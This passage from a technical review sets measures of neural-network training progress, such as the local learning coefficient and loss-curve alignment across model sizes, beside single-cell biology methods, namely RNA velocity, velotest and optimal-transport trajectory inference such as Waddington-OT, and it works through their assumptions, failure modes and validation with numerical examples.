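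The paths are similar partly because most networks start near ignorance and any network that fits its training data closely must finish near truth. In most runs, only the middle of the path could differ much. The paths were less alike on the test images, where the networks did not all finish near truth. Progress followed training error closely overall (R² = 0.95), but among networks with low error, one convolutional design had unusually low progress and the large residual network had unusually high progress.

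The method also relies on a known correct answer for each image. Text often has several reasonable next tokens, so no language model could reach an end point that gives the actual next token a probability of 1 every time.

### The local learning coefficient and stages of training

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much freedom the weights have to change without raising the loss much. Take all the settings near a checkpoint whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

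V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC, and the formula omits a slower logarithmic factor. If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the area is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the first region 100-fold and the second only tenfold. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, so the LLC is something like a count of the weights that matter.

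To estimate it, Hoogland and colleagues start a random walk at the checkpoint, with a pull that keeps the walk nearby, and measure how much higher the loss is on average along the way:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples, and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. The estimates were stable in practice, but the team says explaining why is an open problem.

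"Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers" tracks two small transformers, a language model with about 3 million weights and a model with about 50,000 weights that learns linear regression from examples in its input. It places stage boundaries where the smoothed curve of the local learning coefficient (LLC) has zero or nearly zero slope against the logarithm of steps. The boundaries depend on the smoothing, the checkpoint spacing, the threshold for "nearly zero" and the choice between steps and log steps. A peak has zero slope on either clock. But the slope against log steps is the step number multiplied by the slope against steps, so on a stretch that never becomes quite flat, the choice of clock can create or remove a boundary.

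The team then looked for changes in the language model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage:

| Stage | Steps | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common longer sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token develop, and the LLC falls |
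| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what came next |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change |

The agreement is good for LM1, where the model's predictions came closest to simple token-pair statistics around the end of the stage. It is less clear for LM2 through LM4, because the mechanism that includes the induction heads developed across several stages. The heads involved began to work together in LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

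The regression model learned to predict without the examples in the first stage and to use them in the second. In the next two stages, it got worse on unusually large inputs and many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero. The team found no significant change in the fifth stage. Because they fixed the stages first and then searched for matching changes, these results do not show how many important changes happen in the middle of a stage. When the team published the work in 2025 as *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they had dropped the word "drives" from the title, and the abstract claimed only "suggestive evidence" of a link.

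The stage boundaries were fairly repeatable. All five seeds of the language model passed through LM1 to LM4, although LM5 split into two stages in three of them. The regression model had the same five stages in every seed. The LLC would be a bad clock because it rises and falls, so it can have the same value at several points in a run. The boundaries are more useful as landmarks, since a researcher could line up two runs at the start of LM4 even if they reached it at different steps.

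### Aligning models of different sizes

Two recent papers line up the loss curves of models of different sizes. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) divides the computation used and the loss by their final values, which makes the curves nearly coincide. If the learning rate decays during the run, the curves differ less between model sizes than between random seeds. The match fails if researchers do not adjust the training settings properly as the models grow. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) gets a similar match by using the fraction of training completed as the clock and giving every model the same number of tokens per weight.

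Both methods set the end of every run to 1, which forces the curves to meet there. Biologists run the same risk when they rescale pseudotime in each sample. Models with matching loss curves may also have learned different things. Picozzi came closer to testing this by tracking 300 facts in Pythia models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size. A model counted as having learned a fact once it consistently preferred the right answer to an alternative by a set margin. When Picozzi lined up the 70-million and 160-million models by held-out loss, their totals of learned facts differed by a median of 2.1 out of 300, about a third of the error from lining them up by step. The result favours loss as a clock, but this comparison covers only two small models from one family, and Picozzi calls it descriptive.

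Loss plausibly works well because its fall is roughly a running total of what a model has learned, weighted by how much each token's loss fell. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens in models with up to 6 billion parameters, over more than 110 runs. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short period and then levelled off, at similar times in runs with different seeds. The overall loss fell smoothly because different tokens dropped at different times. Two models could reach the same overall loss by learning different tokens, and Picozzi's comparison would not detect the difference because it matches only the number of facts learned.

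## Can RNA velocity tell which way a cell is moving?

Pseudotime puts cells in order, but a biologist still has to decide which end came first. RNA velocity infers the direction from the cells' own RNA. *RNA velocity of single cells* (La Manno, Soldatov et al., 2018) showed that ordinary sequencing data contain both newly made and finished RNA, and that their balance indicates whether a gene's activity is rising or falling. The method therefore estimates the drift at each cell's state from one snapshot, much as the gradient estimates a network's drift at one checkpoint.

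### New RNA and finished RNA

A new RNA copy of a gene contains stretches called introns, which the cell removes by splicing before it uses the RNA, so a molecule that still has an intron is usually young. Sequencing protocols use a primer meant to bind the tail of finished mRNA, but it also binds sequences inside introns that resemble the tail. La Manno and colleagues found unspliced sequence in 15–25% of reads from common protocols. To check that these reads came from new RNA, they gave cultured human cells a chemical that enters only newly made RNA, and sampled the cells after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. The results for 83% of genes fitted a simple model in which unspliced RNA turns into spliced RNA.

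When a gene switches on, its unspliced RNA rises first and its spliced RNA follows. When it switches off, the unspliced RNA falls first. Two equations describe this:

du/dt = α − βu

ds/dt = βu − γs

Here u and s are the amounts of the gene's unspliced and spliced RNA in a cell. The cell copies the gene at rate α, splices the copies at rate β and breaks down the spliced RNA at rate γ. The gene's velocity is ds/dt, or βu − γs. Sequencing measures u and s but not the rates, which the analyst has to estimate.

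If α stays constant for long enough, the cell makes finished RNA as fast as it loses it, so βu = γs. The ratio u/s is then γ/β, whatever the value of α. On a plot of u against s, cells at this steady state lie on a straight line through the origin. La Manno and colleagues' program, velocyto, fits the line to the cells with the most and the least RNA from the gene, because these are the most likely to be at steady state. Cells above the line have more new RNA than they need to replace the finished RNA they lose, so the amount of finished RNA is rising. As *Paradigms, innovations, and biological applications of RNA velocity* explains, velocyto sets β to 1 for every gene, which makes the slope equal to γ.

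Consider a cell with u = 4 and s = 6:

| Estimate of γ | Finished RNA made (βu) | Finished RNA lost (γs) | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |

The counts are the same in both rows, but the arrow points in opposite directions. The sign changes at γ = 2/3.

This error can easily arise. Suppose the true γ is 0.5, but the cells with the most RNA from this gene are still accumulating it, with u = 8 and s = 10, and would eventually reach s = 16. The program treats these cells as settled, so it takes the slope of the line fitted through them, 0.8, as γ and reports that the gene is falling in our cell when it is rising.

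### Fitting the whole curve

*Generalizing RNA velocity to transient cell states through dynamical modeling* (2019) introduced scVelo, a program whose dynamical model does not need any cells to have reached a steady state and lets each gene have its own splicing rate. The model assumes that a gene switches on, is transcribed at a constant rate for a while and then switches off. The two equations then have an exact solution, which traces a loop on the plot of u against s. Cells where the gene's expression is rising lie on the upper side of the loop, and those where it is falling lie on the lower side.

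For a gene that starts from zero with α = 4, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, the rising side is

u = 4(1 − e^(−t)), s = 8(1 − e^(−t/2))²

At times 1, 2 and 4, u is 2.5, 3.5 and 3.9, while s is 1.2, 3.2 and 6.0. The last point nearly matches the cell in the table, whose s is heading for 8. Cells spread along this curve show its shape even if none has reached the end. scVelo alternates between assigning each cell a time on the current curve and adjusting the rates to fit the cells better.

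The curve doesn't show how fast the cells move along it. If α, β and γ all double, the cells follow the same curve at twice the speed, so the two cases look the same in a snapshot. *Pumping the brakes on RNA velocity* (Zheng, Stein-O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes κ-velo, a method that tries to determine the speed by assuming that cells are crowded where they move slowly. As with pseudotime, this works only if the laboratory sampled all stages fairly.

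scVelo also fits each gene separately, so a cell can be early according to one gene and late according to another. The program combines these times into one afterwards, but the fits themselves don't have to agree. This is one of the main objections of Gorin, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *RNA velocity unraveled*, who also found that the more flexible model is not always the more accurate one. In La Manno and colleagues' data from a human embryo's forebrain, stem cells called radial glia develop into neurons. velocyto's arrows pointed the right way, while scVelo's reversed the trajectory.

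### Testing the assumptions

Both programs treat splicing and degradation rates as constant along the whole trajectory, and scVelo lets the copying rate switch up only once and down only once. Gorin and colleagues saw little reason to expect this pattern across thousands of genes. Among La Manno and colleagues' example genes, only ELAVL4 appeared to have a symmetric pulse of activity. According to Zheng and colleagues, a later review by developers of both programs attributes some known failures to genes whose copying rate jumps partway through development. Such a jump can cause the error in the table because cells just after it have a lot of new RNA, which makes the fitted line too steep, so earlier cells seem to be shutting the gene down.

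Cells also copy most genes in bursts. Just after a burst, a cell has extra unspliced RNA and lies above the line, as if the gene were switching on. Later, mostly spliced RNA remains and the cell lies below the line, as if the gene were switching off. Gorin and colleagues simulated a population in which genes burst but no cell developed into anything else, and the standard procedure still produced a flow. The usual filter does little to prevent this because it keeps genes whose unspliced and spliced counts are correlated, and bursts produce that correlation on their own.

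A third assumption is that a gene has the same kinetics in every cell type. La Manno and colleagues found that about 11% of genes needed two slopes across 48 cell types from adult mice. If γ is 0.5 in one cell type and 0.8 in another, a gene with u = 4 and s = 6 is rising in the first type and falling in the second, and no single line can be right for both. Gorin and colleagues say that assuming constant splicing and degradation rates across a lineage is a potentially severe source of error, with no simple way to detect it.

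Most genes have only a few counts per cell, so the programs also smooth the data before fitting, replacing each count with an average over the cell's neighbours. La Manno and colleagues averaged over 5 to 550 neighbours in different analyses, and scVelo uses 30 by default. When Gorin and colleagues varied the number on the forebrain data, the estimates of γ/β shifted and no value stood out as best. In data they simulated to meet the model's assumptions, with no measurement noise, the smoothed counts tended to fall within a factor of ten of the true averages, and the fit to the extreme cells recovered γ/β to within roughly the same margin. In the example above, an error of 60% in γ was enough to reverse the arrow, although it would take a larger error for cells far from the line.

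The share of cells in which a gene's expression appeared to be rising was steadier than the estimated rates. Gorin and colleagues conclude that velocyto is better understood as sorting genes into "rising" and "falling" than as measuring speed. To test this, they kept only the sign of each velocity. The arrows on the final map were about as good as before. They did find that velocity recovered the main features of a trajectory in simulations designed as a best case.

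### From thousands of genes to one arrow

A cell's full velocity has one number per gene, but most readers see it as an arrow on a two-dimensional map. The map-making methods in common use, such as UMAP, have no simple rule for placing a point that was not among the original cells, so a program cannot just mark where the cell will be in an hour. La Manno and colleagues instead built the arrow from the cell's neighbours:

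arrow of cell i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (map position of cell j − map position of cell i)

The weight wᵢⱼ is large if moving from cell i to cell j would change gene expression in the direction of cell i's velocity. The arrow is therefore a weighted average of directions towards cells already on the map. If a cell is developing into a type that the laboratory didn't sample, its arrow has to point somewhere else.

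Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with data from the developing mouse pancreas, where scVelo's arrows lead from precursor cells to insulin-producing beta cells, as biologists expect. When they removed the beta cells before drawing the arrows, without changing any gene's velocity, the precursors' arrows turned towards alpha cells, a different fate. If one patient's sample lacked a cell type that another's contained, a researcher comparing them could mistake this effect for a biological difference.

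The length of the arrows is even less informative. Zheng and colleagues simulated 500 cells with 10 genes and little noise, and drew the arrows from the true velocities. The directions were nearly all correct, but the lengths had no meaningful relationship with the true speeds. A direct projection onto principal components, which doesn't use neighbours, preserved speed much better, with a correlation of 0.9. When speed was estimated from the counts, the estimates were poor except at the lowest noise levels.

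The team then made the noise five times larger. The cells had formed a clean path on the map, but now they formed a ball, with time running clockwise around it. scVelo's estimates, drawn in the usual way, showed a smooth flow from left to upper right, but more than half of the individual arrows differed strongly from the true ones. The error came largely from the neighbour graph, which the noise had distorted. Replacing it with the graph from the noise-free data corrected much of the error, mostly by improving the smoothing before the fit, but researchers don't have that graph for real cells. They also can't treat a smooth flow as reliable evidence of success, because averaging over neighbours makes arrows agree whether or not they are right.

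A picture that shows cells moving in the right direction is weak evidence that the gene velocities behind it are correct. In another experiment, fluorescent proteins showed each cell's position in the cell cycle, and scVelo's steady-state and dynamical models both gave a correct flow around the cycle. But the two models' velocities for individual genes had a median correlation of only 0.4, and for a typical gene they gave opposite directions in about 30% of cells.

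Some researchers treat RNA velocity arrows that follow the shape of a map as evidence that the map is good. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the arrows are built from the map's own neighbours. Drawing the arrows on an existing map is still normal. For example, *Multimodal single-cell profiling identifies nclTECs and links chromatin remodeling to TEC differentiation*, a study of thymus cells, computed velocities with scVelo and displayed them on UMAP coordinates from an earlier step of its analysis.

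### velotest

Bischoff, Poličar and colleagues (2026), in *velotest*, provide a way to check whether each arrow on a map reflects the cell's velocity in the full gene space. For one cell, the test works as follows:

1. It finds the cell's 200 nearest neighbours on the map and keeps those within 22.5° of the arrow on either side.
2. It goes back to the full data and calculates the cosine similarity between the cell's velocity and the direction to each of these neighbours. The value is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
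3. It averages these values to get the arrow's score.
4. It scores every other direction the arrow could have had, leaving out those within about 10° because a reader could hardly tell them apart.

The p-value is the share of alternative directions that score at least as well as the arrow. Excluding directions within 10° of the arrow leaves 340° of alternatives. If directions covering 17° of that range score at least as well, the p-value is 17/340 = 0.05.

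The test runs once per cell, so Bischoff and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For the 3,696 cells in the pancreas data, a 5% cutoff becomes about 0.000014, or less than a hundredth of a degree out of 340°. An arrow therefore passes only if almost no other direction scores as well. The team accepts that this will reject some reasonable arrows and adds a second check for the map as a whole. If the arrows were random, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a cluster near 0 is evidence that the map contains real information. Neighbouring cells share neighbours, so their p-values are not independent, and the margin of error around this even spread is probably too narrow.

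They applied the test to standard data sets from the pancreas, a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus, bone marrow and early blood formation, to immune cells from Covid patients, and to two data sets that record where cells sit in the tissue. Only a small subset of arrows passed overall, but the quality varied a great deal:

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Pancreas | The map supports the main flow from precursors to beta cells. scVelo's simpler "stochastic" model also shows flows involving a rarer type, epsilon cells, that the test does not support |
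| Dentate gyrus | Mostly well represented, except in isolated clusters |
| Covid immune cells | Few arrows pass, and the p-values are spread almost evenly |
| Mouse brain, with tissue positions | Well and poorly represented arrows form separate clusters |

In the pancreas, the stochastic model's map appears to show epsilon cells turning into beta cells, which biologists do not expect. Velotest can also find the highest-scoring direction for each cell, and here that direction was the opposite of the one on the map. The high-dimensional velocities were therefore consistent with the expected biology, and the map had introduced the error. The Covid result matters because Wilk and colleagues, who collected those data, had based a hypothesis on a velocity map. Bischoff and colleagues could not reproduce that exact map, but they advise against drawing conclusions from the version they made.

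They also compared ways of drawing the pancreas arrows. With the stochastic velocities, 5% of arrows passed on a map from veloviz, a program that uses velocity to lay out the cells, and 3.2% passed with Nyström projection. The strict correction makes these percentages hard to interpret on their own, and Bischoff and colleagues recommend using them only to compare methods.

velotest takes both the velocities and the map as given. If an error in γ reverses a cell's velocity, an arrow that faithfully shows the reversed velocity will pass. The test can therefore catch the problems Zheng and colleagues found in drawing arrows, but not the ones Gorin and colleagues found in estimating the rates.

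### Where velocity agrees with known biology

La Manno and colleagues tested their method on several processes whose direction was already known. In mouse liver sampled over 24 hours, each gene's unspliced RNA level resembled its spliced RNA level at the next time point. In 385 cells from a mouse embryo, the velocity arrows pointed from Schwann cell precursors to the hormone-producing chromaffin cells of the adrenal gland, a direction already confirmed by experiments that permanently marked the precursors. In 18,213 cells from the developing mouse hippocampus, a random walk run backwards along the velocities ended at radial glia, which earlier marking experiments had identified as the source of the lineage. Pseudotime methods need a biologist to supply this starting point, but here it could be inferred from the velocities.

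This is good evidence that unspliced RNA contains information about direction, but weaker evidence that any particular arrow is correct. One of the paper's checks is also partly circular. The team confirmed that unspliced RNA rises and falls before spliced RNA along a pseudotime in the human forebrain, but they had used the velocities to choose the direction of that pseudotime. The conclusion still holds because the direction is known independently in this case.

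In the original paper, the method also failed to find a consistent direction among the stem cells of the mouse intestine, perhaps because they change slowly or because the cell cycle obscured the signal. La Manno and colleagues traced errors in individual genes to alternative splicing, to RNA that doesn't code for protein and to genes observed only far from steady state. The cell cycle itself is an unusually favourable case for the method. Zheng and colleagues examined ten data sets and found that the only well-fitted genes seen both rising and falling were cell-cycle genes. They caution against expecting the same performance elsewhere. Success on cells whose direction is already known does not establish how often the method fails when the direction is unknown, which is when most biologists want to use it.

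### Uncertainty and better models

Newer programs address several of these criticisms. As Zheng and colleagues describe, UniTVelo gives each cell a single time shared by all its genes, so a cell can't be early for one gene and late for another. Others, such as veloVI, Pyro-Velocity and *BayVel* (2025), use probabilistic models that can return a range of velocities instead of a single value. If the data are compatible with any γ from 0.5 to 0.8, the velocity in the first example could be anywhere between −0.8 and +1, so its direction is unknown, which a single estimate would hide.

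Such a range covers uncertainty within the model. If the model assumes constant rates but the rates change, adding more cells will narrow the range without making it correct. Some errors can therefore lead a program to assign high confidence to the wrong direction.

Comparisons between programs often fail to settle which is more accurate. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) compared veloVI and scVelo on the pancreas data. veloVI found five final cell types and scVelo found four, and veloVI's velocities were more consistent (0.92 against 0.80). The number of final cell types is useful because biologists know which types the pancreas produces. Consistency measures how well a cell's velocity matches its neighbours', so the smooth but wrong flow in Zheng and colleagues' simulation would also score well.

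*Coupling cellular trajectories and RNA kinetics on continuous expression manifolds with ManifoldVelo* (2026) describes a model that, after training on paired spliced and unspliced counts, can predict velocities for other cells from spliced RNA alone. For those cells, the direction comes entirely from their resemblance to the training cells, so the prediction lacks the independent evidence that made velocity attractive.

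### Labelling new RNA

Instead of using introns to identify new RNA, a laboratory can mark it. In metabolic labelling, researchers give living cells a modified building block of RNA for a known length of time and then count labelled and unlabelled molecules separately. This supplies the clock that a snapshot of spliced and unspliced RNA lacks. Suppose a gene's total RNA is steady, and ignore the short delay for splicing. After T hours, the labelled share is

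1 − e^(−γT)

With γ = 0.5 per hour, 39% of the gene's RNA is labelled after one hour, and with γ = 0.8 it is 55%. The two values that gave opposite arrows in the first example are therefore easy to tell apart if the laboratory counts enough molecules. Once γ is known, the amount of labelled RNA in a single cell gives its copying rate, and the velocity is the copying rate minus the rate of loss.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping transcriptomic vector fields of single cells*, built a program called Dynamo around this kind of data and applied it to human blood formation. They argue that it avoids the pitfalls of velocities based on splicing. It doesn't need to assume a common splicing rate, and it gives velocities in real units of time. But a burst during the labelling period still looks like a gene switching on, and the neighbour-based method of drawing arrows has the same faults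 whatever the source of the velocities. Dynamo also fits a continuous field that extends into regions where no cells were observed, and the arrows there depend entirely on the fitted function.

Labelling can also be used to check ordinary RNA velocity, but few such checks exist. Zheng and colleagues cite a comparison of three genes in which velocities from labelling and from splicing agreed poorly. They add that the two approaches measure slightly different aspects of how a cell makes RNA, so error in the splicing estimates may not explain all of the disagreement. Labelling is hard to use more widely because cells must be alive to take up the label. For tissue that is already frozen, and for most samples taken directly from patients, intron reads are still the only record of which RNA was new.

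## How does optimal transport link cells sampled at different times?

RNA velocity estimates where cells are heading from a single snapshot. When a laboratory samples the same process on several days, optimal transport can supply the missing coupling between the samples by assuming that cells change as little as the marginals allow. (In a training run the coupling between checkpoints is known, so transport could help only with the steps in between.)

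### The cheapest rearrangement

Optimal transport began in 1781, when Gaspard Monge asked how to move soil into fortifications with the least work. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich restated the question as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard methods can solve.

For cells, let c(x, y) be the cost of moving one unit of the population from state x to state y, and let π(x, y) be the amount that a coupling moves. Optimal transport chooses the coupling with the lowest total cost,

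Σ c(x, y) π(x, y)

among all those that match both marginals. The cost is usually the squared distance between the two states.

The three cells from the first section were at 0, 1 and 2 at noon and at 1, 2 and 3 an hour later. Pairing A moves each cell by 1, so its average squared distance is 1. Pairing B moves one cell by 3 and leaves the others where they are, so its average is 3, and optimal transport selects A. With plain distance, both pairings would average 1. Squaring penalizes one long move more than several short ones with the same total distance. The preference for A rests on the assumption that cells change little between samples, which is more plausible over six hours than over a week.

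Plain optimal transport tends to send each early cell to a single destination, but an uncommitted cell can have descendants of several types. Schiebinger, Shu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal-transport analysis of single-cell gene expression sheds light on reprogramming*, introduced a program called Waddington-OT that adds an entropy term:

Σ c(x, y) π(x, y) + ε Σ π(x, y) log π(x, y)

The new term is lowest when the coupling spreads its mass widely, and ε sets the trade-off between spreading the mass and keeping the total distance small. The solution has the form π(x, y) = a(x) b(y) exp(−c(x, y)/ε). A fast algorithm finds the factors a and b by rescaling the rows and columns in turn until their sums match the marginals.

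Waddington-OT divides all transport costs by their median and sets ε to 0.05 by default. If two later cells have the same factor b but the transport cost to the second is 0.05 higher, the second receives e⁻¹, or 37%, as much of the early cell's mass as the first. If the cost is 0.25 higher, it receives less than 1%. Spreading the mass also allows for the later cells being only stand-ins for the real descendants.

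### Cells that divide and die

Unlike soil, cells multiply, so the links that optimal transport finds depend on how much each cell type is assumed to grow. For example, an early sample might have equal numbers of two cell types, A at state 0 and B at state 3, while the later sample has 75% of its cells at 0.5 and 25% at 3.5. If A and B grow equally, each supplies half of the later population, so half of B's descendants must move to 0.5 to make up the 75% there. If A leaves three times as many descendants as B, A supplies exactly 75% and none of B's descendants have to move to 0.5.

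| Assumed growth | A's descendants | B's descendants | Average move from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | All at 0.5 | Half at 0.5, half at 3.5 | −1 |
| Three times higher for A | All at 0.5 | All at 3.5 | +0.5 |

If A really grew threefold, assuming equal growth would invent a conversion from B to A's type and reverse the drift at B.

Waddington-OT allows for growth in two ways. First, it rescales the early marginal P by an estimated growth rate g(x), where Δt is the time between samples:

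Q(x) = P(x) g(x)^Δt / Σ P(z) g(z)^Δt

Second, it relaxes the marginals, so that the coupling can depart from them at a price. With P′ as the later marginal, the full objective is to minimise

Σ c π + ε Σ π log π + λ₁ KL(row sums of π | Q) + λ₂ KL(column sums of π | P′)

Here KL(a | b) = Σ [a log(a/b) − a + b], which is zero when a and b are equal and increases as they move apart. The row sum for an early cell is its share of the later population. By default λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 50, so the coupling matches the later sample closely but can revise the growth estimates. The program solves the problem several times, using each set of row sums as the next estimate of growth.

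In the example, the median cost is 3.25, so the rescaled cost of reaching 0.5 is 1.92 from B and 0.08 from A. Even if the program starts from equal growth, λ₁ = 1 is weak enough that it drops the crossing and estimates threefold growth for A. With λ₁ = 5, the first pass would still send about 39% of B's descendants across.

This flexibility can also cause the opposite error. If A and B actually grow equally and half of B's descendants convert, the two samples look exactly the same as before, and the program again reports threefold growth and no conversion. Lavenant, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference*, trace the problem to the data, which contain only the relative abundance of cells.

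Analysts therefore look for outside evidence about growth. *Cellular population dynamics shape the route to human pluripotency* describes a common approach, which calculates each cell's birth and death rates from the activity of genes involved in cell division and death. A study of mouse embryos, *Direct specification of lymphatic endothelium from mesenchymal progenitors*, lacked clear information about growth, so it started from equal rates and relied on the relaxed marginals for any correction. Relaxation also helps with sampling noise. If a rare type stays at 5% of the population but makes up 4% of one sample and 6% of the next, it appears to have grown by half.

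### Ancestors and descendants

Each row of the coupling shows where an early cell's descendants probably are, and each column shows where a later cell's ancestors probably were. To cover a longer period, Waddington-OT multiplies the couplings for successive intervals.

Suppose a cell on day 0 has 80% of its descendants in state M on day 1 and 20% in state S. Between days 1 and 2, half of the descendants of M cells become stem cells, and none of the descendants of S cells do. Ignoring growth, the share of the day 0 cell's descendants that are stem cells on day 2 is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. To find ancestors, the program reads the tables backwards. For a group of cells on day 18, it finds a weighted set of probable ancestors on day 17.5, then on day 17, and so on to day 0.

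Multiplying the tables assumes that a cell's next move depends only on its present state (the Markov property). The product usually differs from a coupling calculated directly between the first and last samples, and Schiebinger and colleagues advise against direct calculation across long gaps.

### Eighteen days of reprogramming

Schiebinger and colleagues applied the program to reprogramming, in which a few added genes turn ordinary body cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), which resemble the stem cells of an early embryo. They took fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) from a mouse embryo and switched on four such genes on day 0. On day 8 they switched the genes off and grew the cells in a medium containing serum or a serum-free medium called 2i. In the main experiment they sequenced 259,155 cells at 39 time points, mostly 12 hours apart, over 18 days, and kept 251,203 after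 quality checks.

The couplings pointed to an early and gradual split. Some cells became stromal, resembling supportive tissue, while others lost their fibroblast identity and began to look like epithelial cells, which line surfaces in the body. The ancestors of the two groups differed by 30% on day 3 and by 60% on day 6. After day 8, the second group gave rise to iPSCs, placenta-like cells and, in serum only, neural cells. About 40% of cells on day 8.5 were on the path to iPSCs, compared with about 10% on day 10 in 2i and 1% on day 11 in serum. According to the couplings, very few ancestors of iPSCs were placenta-like cells, although on the team's two-dimensional map iPSCs also appeared to arise through those cells.

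Accounting for growth made a large difference to the inferred trajectories. In 2i, cells resembling iPSCs rose from 12% of the population on day 11.5 to at least 80% on day 15. If all cells had grown equally, more than three-quarters of the other cells would have had to become iPSC-like in three and a half days. Methods that used the sampling times but ignored growth inferred that many dying stromal cells turned into iPSCs. Methods that ignored the sampling times did worse. For example, Monocle 2 placed day 18 cells between day 0 and day 8. Schiebinger and colleagues made these comparisons themselves, on the data they had designed their program for.

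They also tested the couplings by leaving out a time point. They predicted its population from the coupling between the samples on either side, then compared the prediction with the cells they had left out. The baseline was the difference between batches of cells collected at the same time. The predictions were about as close to the real cells as the batches were to one another, but they became worse as the interval grew. The results were stable when the team removed cells or reads, or changed the starting growth rates or the program's settings.

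This test gives only indirect evidence about ancestry, because it checks the population at the missing time. In the three-cell example, pairing A predicts cells at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 at half past twelve, while pairing B predicts 1, 1.5 and 2, so a sample taken then would distinguish them. But couplings that predict the same population at the missing time would score equally well. The stability of the results when growth rates change is also hard to interpret, because either the program corrected the rates or the test is insensitive to them.

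*Gateway analysis reveals transient molecular programs at cell-fate transitions* later used the inferred iPSC probabilities as a benchmark for a new method. The paper treats them as useful because a different calculation produced them, but both calculations use the same cells, so an error caused by the data could affect both.

Laboratory experiments independently supported two of the predictions. Of the gene regulators that biologists had not already linked to successful reprogramming, Obox6, a gene of unknown function, had the strongest association with it. Fewer than 1% of cells expressed Obox6 before day 12, but 94% of those were biased towards the epithelial-like group. Activating Obox6 together with the original four genes roughly doubled reprogramming efficiency in 2i and raised it by more in serum.

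The second prediction concerned GDF9, a signalling protein. Its gene was active in stromal cells, and the gene for its likely receptor was active in iPSCs. Other researchers had added GDF9 on days 0 to 2 without success. Schiebinger and colleagues found that the predicted signal began on day 8, so they added the protein daily from then on. At the highest dose, efficiency rose four- to fivefold on average.

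Both results are good evidence that the analysis can find useful genes and, for GDF9, useful timing. They are weaker evidence that the couplings are correct, because the analysis could pick out a gene active mainly in iPSCs and their close relatives even if some of the inferred ancestry were wrong.

### Fitting all the times together

Waddington-OT treats each interval separately, so it fits the noise in every sample. Suppose a population's average state moves steadily from 0 at noon to 1 at one o'clock and 2 at two o'clock, but the one o'clock sample averages 1.4. Separate couplings would give a speed of 1.4 in the first hour and 0.6 in the second. A method that fits all three samples together can treat part of the 0.4 difference as sampling error.

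Lavenant and colleagues developed such a method, Global Waddington-OT. It searches over distributions of whole paths, R, and minimises

τ KL(R | W) + (1/λ) Σᵢ Δtᵢ KL(ρᵢ | Rᵢ)

W is pure diffusion with diffusivity τ, ρᵢ is the slightly blurred sample at time i, Rᵢ is the marginal of R at that time, and Δtᵢ is the interval to the next sample. The first term favours paths that resemble undirected random motion, and the second favours paths that fit the data. A larger λ gives more smoothing. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

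Lavenant and colleagues proved that this approach can recover the true process under three main conditions:

1. The drift always points downhill on a smooth potential, which may change over time.
2. The analyst knows the diffusivity.
3. No cell divides or dies.

Many processes can then have the same distribution of cells at every moment, but the real one is the closest to pure diffusion. If the sampling times become dense, and the smoothing and blurring then shrink to zero, the fitted paths converge to the real ones. One independently sampled cell per time point is enough for this, because populations at neighbouring times are nearly identical. A hundred cells collected one at a time over a short window therefore provide almost the same information as a hundred collected at once.

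The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not show how many time points a laboratory needs. The proof applies to a bounded space without edges, such as the surface of a sphere, but gene expression space is not such a space. The program allows cells to occupy only states that appear in the data, and there is no convergence proof for this step. To handle cell division and death, the program alternates a transport step with a growth step whose rates the user supplies, which the theorem does not cover either.

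### Schrödinger bridges and flow matching

In 1932 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger studied how particles that move at random are most likely to have travelled between two observed arrangements. A Schrödinger bridge is the process that matches both arrangements while staying as close as possible to a chosen reference process. If the reference is pure diffusion, the probability of moving from x to y over a time Δt is proportional to

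K(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / (2τΔt))

Minimising KL(π | K) over couplings that match both marginals gives the same answer as entropic optimal transport with squared distance and ε = 2τΔt. The entropy term therefore represents random movement, and ε should be proportional to the time between samples. By default, Waddington-OT sets ε to 0.05 times the median cost, regardless of the interval. If the median cost stays about the same, sampling twice as often with this default doubles the amount of random movement in the combined coupling.

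Pure diffusion has no preferred direction, which makes it a poor reference for some systems. Zhang (2024), in *Joint trajectory and network inference via reference fitting*, simulated an eight-dimensional system whose drift included a rotation, and sampled 100 points at each of ten times. Couplings based on pure diffusion did not recover the rotation. Zhang then let the reference have a linear drift and alternated between fitting the drift and fitting the couplings, which recovered the rotation. The method also inferred which genes affect which in a simulated network of eight genes. It scored 0.84 out of 1 when the data included experiments with three genes switched off, and 0.54 without them.

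Flow matching, a technique from generative AI, turns couplings into a continuous motion. It draws a pair of cells (x, y) from a coupling, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and finds the point on the line between them, xₜ = (1 − t)x + ty. A neural network v then learns to predict the pair's velocity from the point and the time, by minimising the average of

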